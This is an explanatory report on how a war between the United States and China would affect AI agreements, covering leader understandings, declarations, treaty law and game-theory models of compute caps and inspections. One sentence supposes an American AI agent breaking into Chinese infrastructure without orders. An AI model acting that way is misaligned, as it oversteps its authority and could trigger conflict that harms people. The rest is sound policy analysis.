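# How War Between Major Powers Would Affect Global AI Governance

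## AI agreements between rival powers at the end of 2026

Governments have made agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019, when the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted common principles for it. Most later agreements cover civilian matters such as safety testing and discrimination. Fewer cover military matters, such as how far a commander may leave a decision to a machine. Any agreement has limited reach without the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available.

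The United States and China are also military rivals, and their troops last fought each other in the Korean War of 1950–53. Since 2019, Russia has invaded Ukraine and the United States has gone to war with Iran, but no two major powers have fought each other directly. A major power here is a state with enough military and economic weight to make or break a global agreement. The evidence on how a war between major powers would affect AI agreements is therefore all indirect. It comes from treaty law, the effects of earlier wars on weapons limits, the conduct of smaller wars today, and experiments and forecasts.

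### Stages of conflict

How much an agreement suffers probably depends on how bad relations get. In a rivalry, states compete and may do each other real economic harm, but their forces do not fight and neither side expects a fight soon. The United States and China were rivals in this sense at the end of 2026, though on fairly friendly terms. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the November meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping as their third of the year, with a trade truce in place until 10 January 2027. They still competed over chips. Washington had just moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips in third countries, and on 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned of a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain'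 through export curbs*.

A rivalry becomes a crisis when a dispute, such as one over Taiwan, makes leaders think that war could come within days or weeks. Forces go on alert, and each government watches the other for signs of an attack. In a limited war the two sides fight, but both restrain themselves by keeping the fighting to one region, not using nuclear weapons, or pursuing an aim well short of the other's defeat. The Korean War was one example. In a general war each side uses most of its military power, and at least one government believes that its survival is at stake.

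Limited war and general war are both open hostilities, meaning direct armed fighting between states. Sanctions and sending arms to someone else's war do not count as open hostilities. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the sinking of one ship might be part of a crisis or the start of a war, and leaders would not know which.

### Three ways for an agreement to fracture

An agreement fractures when states lose the rules or bodies they shared. The mildest form is suspension, where a party temporarily stops applying the agreement but the agreement still exists. For example, a US–China emergency line would be suspended if nobody answered it during a war and officials staffed it again a year after the ceasefire.

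Cooperation can also split into blocs. The United States and its allies might test AI models by one set of standards while China and its partners use another. Each bloc would have rules, perhaps good ones, but none in common with the enemy. A permanent breakdown goes further, because the agreement ends and the same parties never restore it in the same form.

Withdrawal is a legal step that can lead to any of these. A state withdraws by leaving an agreement under the agreement's exit clause, usually after a notice period. It may rejoin later, and a state can also wreck an agreement without formally leaving. When an agreement stops operating, nobody can tell at first whether it is suspended or has permanently broken down, and it may take decades to find out. Informal understandings are even harder to classify because they tend to have no exit clause or suspension procedure, so a government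 can simply stop honouring them.

### Limits on weapons and how states check them

Agreements that restrain armed forces are a form of arms control, which limits the possession, production or use of weapons. A limit on arsenals restricts how many weapons a state may hold, or which kinds. It matters mainly in peacetime, and war gives both sides a strong reason to build beyond it. A limit on use, such as a ban on letting software launch a missile, restricts what a state may do with its weapons in war, so it matters most once fighting starts.

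States often keep such limits out of reciprocity, each holding back because the other does and only for as long as it does. Each therefore needs some idea of what the other is doing, which is why much of arms control depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count warheads, but AI is much harder to verify. An autonomous weapon system (one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action) can look exactly like a drone that a soldier steers from a distance. The difference is in the software, which an update could change overnight. Computer chips are easier to count than software is to inspect, so the more ambitious proposals for AI treaties start with the chips.

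### Understandings between the American and Chinese leaders

The commitments that bear most directly on a US–China war are also the least formal. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. Trump and Xi appeared to widen this commitment in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In the remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to "major military actions". The narrower wording would not cover nearly all of the thousands of small decisions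 that a modern army makes with software every day.

No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). The Chinese version is vaguer than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". As Volny notes, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and Washington has not explained whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has said how it would monitor the arrangement.

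The same leaders could put agreements in writing when they chose to. At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *APEC Summit* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The declaration is not a treaty, but it is a written statement that each government can be held to.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

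The United States and China also have a forum for discussing AI and a plan for an incident channel, through which each government would notify the other of a dangerous AI event. Their officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their regular trade consultations, China's Commerce Ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN, gave 27 November as the date for the next round. Because the dialogue is part of trade talks and led by a finance minister, a trade dispute could end it long before any war.

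At the Trump–Xi summit in Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to set up the incident channel. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The summit ended with no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and many details of the channel were still unsettled in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. His possible examples of an incident ranged from a stolen model to a market crash.

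Such a channel is useful mostly in a crisis and does not restrict what either country does. If an American AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, broke into Chinese infrastructure without orders, Washington would need a way to tell Beijing that this was not an attack, and Beijing would need a reason to believe it. In the same AFP report, carried by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

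### Political declarations

A political declaration is a written statement of intent that does not legally bind the governments that endorse it. The best known on AI is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, from a summit in Britain on the safety of frontier AI. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed it. They agreed that many AI risks are inherently international and that governments should address them together. The declaration sets no limits, provides for no inspections, and concerns civilian AI far more than weapons. American interest in such statements has since cooled, and the United States declined to sign the one from the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025.

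Two other efforts deal with armed forces directly. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sets out good practice such as careful testing, trained operators and senior review of the riskiest uses. More than fifty states have endorsed it. China has not, so the declaration could not restrain both sides in a war between the two countries. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits' declarations support human control over critical military technologies, according to *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an opinion article by Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). Neither the United States nor China signed the most recent declaration, in February 2026. Greminger, who favours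 cooperation, calls the international efforts so far "mostly disjointed and reactive".

### United Nations bodies

The UN General Assembly has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it. Neither can make rules, and the General Assembly confined both to non-military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The vote is consistent with Trump's statement in Shenzhen, reported by VOA, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

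Countries discuss autonomous weapons in a separate UN forum, a group of government experts that has met since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention is a binding treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but the group's discussions create no legal obligations. The group works by consensus, so any major power can block a text it dislikes.

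### The Council of Europe's convention

One AI agreement is a legally binding treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention obliges its parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Council of Europe's AI convention was not yet in force two years later. *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, by Wahl, explains that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and was still the only party to have done so in September, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Because the EU is not a member of the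 Council, the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Governments have been readier to sign. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists signatures but no ratifications for Canada, Japan and Israel.

The United States signed the treaty in 2024 but has not ratified it. Its signature carries a weak duty, described in Portfolio, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. China has not signed.

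Even if fully ratified, the convention would change little in a war, because Article 3 excludes matters of national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention is the only binding AI treaty among these instruments, so those that do cover armies are not binding.

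### What a strong agreement would look like

At the opposite extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards such AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The proposal is useful even to readers who don't share that view, because it shows how extensive the arrangements for a verified limit on AI might need to be.

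The treaty's central provision is a compute cap, an upper limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The cap is severe, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, four times the limit.

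To enforce the cap, the parties would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence and police agencies would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, while other officials would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to these facilities, because devices for monitoring the chips remotely are not ready.

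A cap on computing power alone would not limit AI capabilities for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train would take only 10<sup>22</sup>, the level below which nobody monitors training, in a little over four years. The proposed treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes would help verify compliance with these restrictions. Scher and colleagues consider the restrictions feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

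A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty, and each country would keep an independent means of checking the other. Penalties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a violator's AI projects. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages.

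They also concede that the treaty would leave the chips in existence, so a state that decided to break out could move quickly. If the chips and their supply chain were destroyed, breaking out might take a decade or more, but the uses of AI that the treaty is meant to preserve would also be lost. War would make the problem worse, since it is hard to imagine either side letting enemy inspectors stay in its data centres. Each side could also use a shared record of chip locations to choose targets.

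The proposal would restrict armies less than its severity suggests. It would stop an army from training a more powerful general-purpose model, but its cap would not by itself stop the army from using the models it already had.

| Instrument | Binding? | Verified? | Applies to military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | No | No | Yes, nuclear decisions only |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | No, and unwritten | No | Yes, scope unclear |
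| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | No | No | Unclear; no public definition of "incident" |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | No | Not directly |
| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | No | Yes, but China has not endorsed it |
| REAIM declarations | No | No | Yes |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | No rules to verify | No |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No, talks only | No | Yes |
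| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force | No inspections | No, it excludes national defence |
| Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty | Would be | Would be, with inspectors on site | Training yes; use of existing models largely no |

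## What treaty law says when the parties go to war

War does not by itself end a treaty. Judges once thought it did, and in 1817 a British admiralty court called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations end when hostilities begin. Six years later, the US Supreme Court held that war at most suspends a treaty that was meant to be permanent. Lawyers now examine each treaty separately. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that works out and writes down the rules of international law, published their fullest guide in 2011. Its *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* also recounts those early cases.

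The draft articles do not bind governments. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2011, but they had not led to a convention by July 2015, according to the International Law Commission's *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*. A foreign ministry would still treat them as good evidence of what the law is, though they rest on less evidence than they appear to. The commission conceded that governments rarely report what they do with their treaties in wartime, and many of its clearest examples date from just after the Second World War.

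### Which treaties survive

Under Article 3 of the draft, fighting does not automatically terminate or suspend a treaty, either between enemies or between a country at war and a neutral. But the article does not presume that treaties continue. Caflisch, the commission's rapporteur on the subject, explains in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* that such a presumption might have contradicted existing law. A lawyer therefore starts with no assumption either way and first looks for a clause about war in the treaty, which governs if it exists. If there is no such clause and ordinary interpretation of the text doesn't settle the matter, the lawyer considers the circumstances.

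Article 6 lists the main factors that affect whether a treaty survives a war. They are the treaty's subject, purpose, content and number of parties, and the war's territorial extent, intensity and duration. A treaty with a hundred neutral members is more likely to survive than one between two enemies, and a brief clash at sea threatens fewer treaties than a general war.

An annex then names twelve kinds of treaty that probably continue at least in part. They include treaties on the law of war, borders, human rights, the environment and diplomatic relations, as well as "multilateral law-making treaties" and the founding charters of international organisations. Arms control is not on the list, but a binding rule on how armies may use autonomous weapons in battle would probably survive because it would belong to the law of war. It is less clear whether a compute cap would fit any of the listed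 categories. Its defenders could argue that it makes law for many countries or sets up an international body, while its opponents could cite a 1929 US Supreme Court ruling that war annuls treaties of a political character, such as alliances. The case for survival would be especially weak if the cap's only members were the United States and China.

### Notice, self-defence and aggression

Under Article 9, a government that wants to suspend or leave a treaty because of a war must notify the other parties. The notice takes effect when they receive it, and they may object within a reasonable time. If a party objects, the question stays open until the two sides settle it. A government that sends no notice remains bound, and one that knowingly keeps following the treaty during the war can lose its right to suspend or leave it because of the war.

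Article 14 also allows a country acting in self-defence to suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with defending itself. The country may not terminate the treaty on that ground, and the right does not cover rules written for war, such as the Geneva Conventions.

Article 15 forbids an aggressor to suspend or leave a treaty because of the war it started if it would gain by doing so. The UN Security Council decides who the aggressor is, but the United States and China can each veto a finding. Without one, the accused country may rely on the ordinary rules. In a US–China war, each government would call the other the aggressor, and the legal status of every notice to suspend or leave a treaty would remain in dispute.

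### The Vienna Convention

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the general rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. China is a party. The United States signed it in April 1970, and the president asked the Senate for its consent the next year, as the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971) records. The Senate has never consented, but American officials accept much of the convention as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

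Article 73 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not settle how war affects treaties. The International Law Commission decided in 1963 to leave the subject out of its draft, partly because covering it would have meant considering whether the war itself was legal. But the convention's grounds for ending a treaty still apply during a war, and two of them matter here.

Article 60 deals with material breach, which means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty. In a larger treaty, a party specially affected by the breach may suspend its obligations towards the offender, but termination requires all the other parties to agree. However, a breach does not release any party from provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people, so if one army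 kills its prisoners, the other must still spare the prisoners it holds. This exception might cover a treaty rule that a human must approve any strike likely to kill civilians, but it almost certainly would not cover a compute cap.

Article 62 lets a government leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A government may not rely on a change that it caused by breaking its own international obligations. American and Chinese negotiators could hardly claim that they did not foresee a war over Taiwan, so either government would struggle to use Article 62 in such a war, even though the war would be a major change of circumstances.

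### Clauses written with war in mind

Some treaties settle the question in advance. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 on land warfare applied only if every country in the war was a party, so one small non-party joining the war could release all the others from their obligations. Governments later abandoned this "general participation clause", and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind their parties towards one another even when a non-party is also fighting. An AI agreement with a general participation clause would be useless in a war over Taiwan, because most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state and it probably could not join.

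Treaties also differ on whether a party can suspend or leave them during a war. The naval treaties signed between the world wars let a party at war suspend the limits they set. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, like the landmine treaty, keeps a country bound until its war is over, even if it has given notice of withdrawal. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty.

Arms control treaties often have a general withdrawal clause. It usually lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. The withdrawing government makes that decision itself, but it normally has to give its reasons and wait through a notice period. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea invoked one in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation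 Treaty, but many governments still do not accept that it has left.

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, collected clauses of this kind in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) to see how a compute cap might end. None of the treaties in the survey defines when its purpose has been achieved and all parties may stop. The treaties mostly provide for a country that wants to leave early.

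| Treaty | Notice of withdrawal | Grounds or restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | No reason needed; only after a minimum term |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months (Finke gives 6) | Supreme interests |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | Supreme interests |
| START, 1991 | 6 months | Supreme interests |
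| New START, 2010 | 3 months | Supreme interests |
| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol, 1985 and 1987 | 1 year | No reason needed; only after 4 years |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year | No reason needed; only after 3 years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | Extraordinary events; no exit during a war |

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI treaty. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have accepted a cap on AI training, and that a country outside the treaty then obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free of the cap by the time the outsider could start training. A much longer notice period might leave the member still bound by the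 cap while the outsider overtook it. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements covered by an earlier study that Finke cites.

Finke's reasoning is sound for a peacetime race with an outsider, which is the case Finke has in mind. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. But in a war between two members over Taiwan, the four-month notice period could last longer than the decisive part of the war, and a government that expected to lose in six weeks would not wait for the period to end.

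### When a state's survival is at stake

The International Court of Justice came close to the hardest version of this problem in its 1996 advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' summary, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), reports that the judges agreed unanimously that any use must comply with the law of war. They split seven to seven on a paragraph stating that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be illegal, but that the court could not decide whether it would be illegal in extreme self-defence, with "the very survival of a State" at stake. The president's casting vote carried the paragraph.

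The judges disagreed about what they had left open. Judge Guillaume argued that states remain free to act where the law sets no rule, so a state may use nuclear weapons as a last resort to survive. President Bedjaoui, whose vote had carried the paragraph, rejected that reading and insisted that even a state fighting for its existence must obey the basic humanitarian rules. Vice-President Schwebel, dissenting, complained that the court had found it had "no opinion" on the supreme issue of the age.

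The opinion is advisory and concerns only nuclear weapons, and the court was influenced by many states' decades of reliance on nuclear deterrence. No comparable practice exists for AI. The judges also confirmed that humanitarian law covers future weapons, which would include autonomous ones. Still, a government facing defeat could argue that its survival justified breaking an AI limit, and the argument would be stronger for some limits than for others. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches leaves the weapons available, so breaking it would rarely be a country's last hope. A compute cap, however, restricts the AI a country can train, and leaders who believed that one more training run would save the country could make Guillaume's argument with some force.

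### The first day of a war over Taiwan

Suppose China attacks Taiwan, the United States defends the island, and American and Chinese forces exchange fire the same day. Each government says it is acting in self-defence. Legally, the war may have begun earlier, since the International Law Commission would count a blockade as war even if nobody fired a shot.

The understanding between Trump and Xi on human control of military AI would offer very little basis for a legal claim. Both the Vienna Convention and the draft articles cover only written agreements. *Treaties*, a textbook chapter, says a one-sided promise can sometimes bind the state that makes it. But a court would want clear evidence that the government meant to bind itself, and a finance minister's account on television and a vague Chinese summary are poor evidence of that. Either side could probably drop the understanding on the first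 day of a war without giving notice or breaking the law. Its forces would still have to obey the law of war in every strike, whether a person or a program chose the target.

States at war are also free to disregard a political declaration, because it creates no legal obligations to suspend. A government that ignored the Bletchley Declaration, for example, would suffer only damage to its reputation.

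If both countries had also joined a compute-cap treaty modeled on Scher and colleagues' proposal, with Finke's exit clause, the treaty would still be in force on the first day of the war. If the war started on 1 March and a government gave notice at once, it could leave the treaty on 1 July. Until then, it could not train a model above the cap unless it could lawfully suspend the treaty. To withdraw, it would also have to show that the war was an extraordinary event related to AI, which would be easier if the enemy was already using AI systems in the fighting.

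Suspension is quicker, and there is a strong case for suspending on-site inspections. The draft by Scher and colleagues also allows for devices that would let the treaty's council switch off chips remotely, and no army would leave such a device working while the enemy sat on the council. Neither party would need to suspend surprise inspections, because these require consensus on a council that at first has only two members, so either could refuse.

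Suspending the cap itself is much harder to justify. A government would have to explain why defending itself required a new and larger model when it could go on using the ones it had. It might argue instead that the cap cannot remain in force without inspections. The law allows a state to suspend part of a treaty only if the rest can operate separately, the suspended part was not essential to the other side's consent, and continuing with the remainder would not be unjust. Inspections were surely essential to both sides' consent, so suspending them probably means suspending the whole treaty. If monitoring is lost, the draft requires operators to turn off any AI chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, but neither army would comply. If one expelled the inspectors and kept its chips running without a valid suspension, it would commit a material breach that the other could act on.

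Other members would also have to decide whether to keep observing the cap. China would still have obligations to Brazil, for example, while it was fighting the United States. But China could not suspend the cap towards the United States alone, because any training run over the limit would breach its obligations to every member. If China's suspension was unlawful, Brazil could suspend the treaty under a part of Article 60 that applies when one member's breach radically changes every party's position. A war between two members could therefore allow the others to lawfully suspend a worldwide cap within weeks.

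### Does the law matter?

Law would probably have little effect on what governments do on the first day of the war. No court is likely to rule while the war lasts, the Security Council cannot act against either warring country, and nearly every AI commitment between the two is too informal for treaty law to cover.

Law has more influence on what happens after the war. While a treaty is suspended, Article 72 of the Vienna Convention bars the parties from acts that would obstruct its return, and under the International Law Commission's draft either former enemy can then call for it to resume. A terminated treaty can return only through a new agreement, which in the United States would normally require another two-thirds vote in the Senate. There is some precedent for a smooth return. In 1948 the British Foreign Office took the view that technical treaties with several parties, such as the postal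 and telegraphic conventions, had only been dormant between the enemies and had revived automatically with the peace. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy gave each Allied power six months to choose which of its earlier treaties with Italy to revive.

The postal conventions were an easy case, however, because delivering letters is much the same job after a war as before it. A compute cap would be harder to resume. If one side had trained a far stronger model during the fighting, resuming the cap would lock in its lead, so the weaker side would have strong reason to refuse. Each army would also have good reason to hide and scatter its chips to protect them from attack, which is the kind of act that obstructs resumption. Suspension would keep the treaty's members and institutions in place, but it could not preserve the military balance that made the treaty acceptable.

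Drafters could reduce the problem by including a wartime clause in the treaty, a practice the commission called "worth encouraging". The clause might suspend inspections as soon as two members began fighting, keep the incident channel open, and require both members to declare their chips and new models within a fixed time after a ceasefire.

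## Strategic theory: why limits hold or fail between enemies

If no court can hold the United States and China to an AI agreement during a war, the agreement lasts only while each government thinks keeping it is in its interest. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when that might be true. A simple model helps separate the several conditions that war changes at once.

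### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two governments have agreed to a compute cap. Each month, each government either keeps to the cap or secretly trains a larger model. If both keep to it, each gets a payoff of R, the reward for mutual restraint. If both cheat, each gets P. If only one cheats, it gets T, for temptation, and the other gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. If the governments play only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get P, although both would have preferred R.

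Repetition can save the cap, because a government that cheats this month may lose the other's restraint in later months. Assume that each side keeps the cap until it discovers cheating and then abandons it for good. Discovery and response take k months, so a cheater collects T for k months and P ever after. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next month compared with this one. Over the whole future, the two choices are then worth:

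- Restraint: R / (1 − δ)
- Cheating: [T(1 − δ<sup>k</sup>) + Pδ<sup>k</sup>] / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − δ<sup>k</sup>) + Pδ<sup>k</sup>, which rearranges to:

δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The left side gets smaller when governments care less about the future or take longer to detect cheating. The right side is a threshold that rises with the temptation to cheat. The table gives worked examples for four situations, using invented payoffs with R fixed at 3 and P at 1.

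| Situation | T | δ | k | δ<sup>k</sup> | Threshold | Value of restraint | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 30 | 14 |
| War, inspectors still present | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 30 | 18 |
| War, inspectors gone | 9 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.729 | 0.75 | 30 | 31.7 |
| War, leaders care less about the future | 9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 10 | 11.3 |

In this example, war nearly doubles the temptation to cheat, but restraint still holds. It fails when the inspectors also leave and cheating goes unanswered for three months instead of one. Losing the inspectors in peacetime would not have ended restraint, since 0.729 is well above the peacetime threshold of 0.5. With these payoffs, the agreement can tolerate six months of undetected cheating in peacetime but only two in wartime.

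In the last row of the table, δ falls to 0.7 while detection stays quick, and restraint would hold in peacetime but not in war. A leader might give the future so little weight because a defeat next month would make later payoffs irrelevant.

War probably also weakens the punishment for cheating. In peacetime, a government caught cheating might lose the cap and also face sanctions or lose a trade deal. Two countries at war have already cut most of those ties, so a cheater has less to lose.

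S does not appear in the condition because the condition assumes that the other side will keep the cap until it discovers cheating. But S matters to a government that isn't sure of this. If S is 0 in peacetime, δ is 0.9 and detection takes one month, restraint is worth trying when the government thinks there is at least a 6% chance that the other side will reciprocate. If war raises T to 9 and lowers S to −8, because falling behind could now mean defeat, the required chance rises to 43%, which may be more confidence than warring governments have in each other.

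### When war changes the game

The calculation assumes that both sides still prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating, but a country that is losing may not. A government might be losing at sea while its AI companies could train a much better model than the enemy's. It will slowly lose the war if both sides keep the cap, but has a chance if both abandon it. Its R is then below its P. If T is 9, R is 1 and P is 3, the threshold is 1.33. Since δ<sup>k</sup> can never exceed 1, no amount of patience or inspection can make the government better off keeping the cap. It has no need to cheat in secret, and an enemy that sees this coming may abandon the cap first.

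If unrestrained AI would probably ruin both countries, however, a government that cheats alone gains nothing, so T falls below R. Each side then has reason to keep the limit as long as it expects the other to do so, even if it could cheat undetected. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states might reach this position over superintelligence, or AI far smarter than humans. In its model, each state either races or pauses, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends mainly on how much harm losing control of the AI would do, compared with the benefit of winning safely.

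If that cost is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is low, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, Roussel and colleagues find two other outcomes. In one, both states would rather pause together but each fears that the other will race, so they need mutual trust more than inspectors. In the other, the leading state pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the trailing state races to overtake it.

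In their model, a smaller advantage for the winner also makes a joint pause easier. War would presumably increase that advantage and make a pause harder, because the loser of the AI race might also lose the war. A shared fear of uncontrolled AI could therefore preserve a limit in wartime, but only if leaders feared the technology more than defeat.

### The cost of catching a cheat

How long a country has to detect cheating and respond depends on the technology as well as the inspectors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has that long to find out and respond. That time shrinks as the pause goes on because both countries keep adding computing power. A secret programme started after one year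 would catch up in 8.6 months, and one started after two years would catch up in 5.7.

As warning times shorten, an agreement requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. An agreement can therefore become unstable without any war or change of government.

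In Gan's model, monitoring does not have to be very good to deter cheating. Each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1 and a successful secret advance at 3.2, so at the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time makes cheating no better than restraint. But the margin is thin. If war raised the value of a successful secret advance to 4 and changed nothing else, the agreement would need about 12.5 months of warning, slightly more than the 12 it has on its first day. Gan's payoffs are only illustrative, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact figure.

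Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. For a country that expects an attack, the larger cost may be what the inspectors learn.

### What inspectors would learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the risk that monitoring will expose a state's military vulnerabilities. In the paper's model, one state might secretly arm and another might monitor it. A deal requires monitoring that is likely enough to catch cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Sometimes satellites and spies can provide enough information without the monitored state's help. If they can't, the monitored state has to let inspectors in, and inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also work out how to attack it.

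Without this conflict between transparency and security, the two states in the model can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, because they can add monitoring until cheating is no longer worthwhile. Distrust alone therefore cannot explain why arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman think that when states refuse enough inspection, it is usually because they fear it would help an enemy.

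Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this failure contributed to the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman also found the problem in negotiations between the world wars and throughout the Cold War. The arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming this problem caused.

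The Iraqi case suggests how a compute cap could collapse in a war even if nobody had cheated. Suppose China expelled American inspectors on the first day only to protect its data centres from attack. Washington could not distinguish this from an attempt to hide a training run, and would probably assume that China was hiding one.

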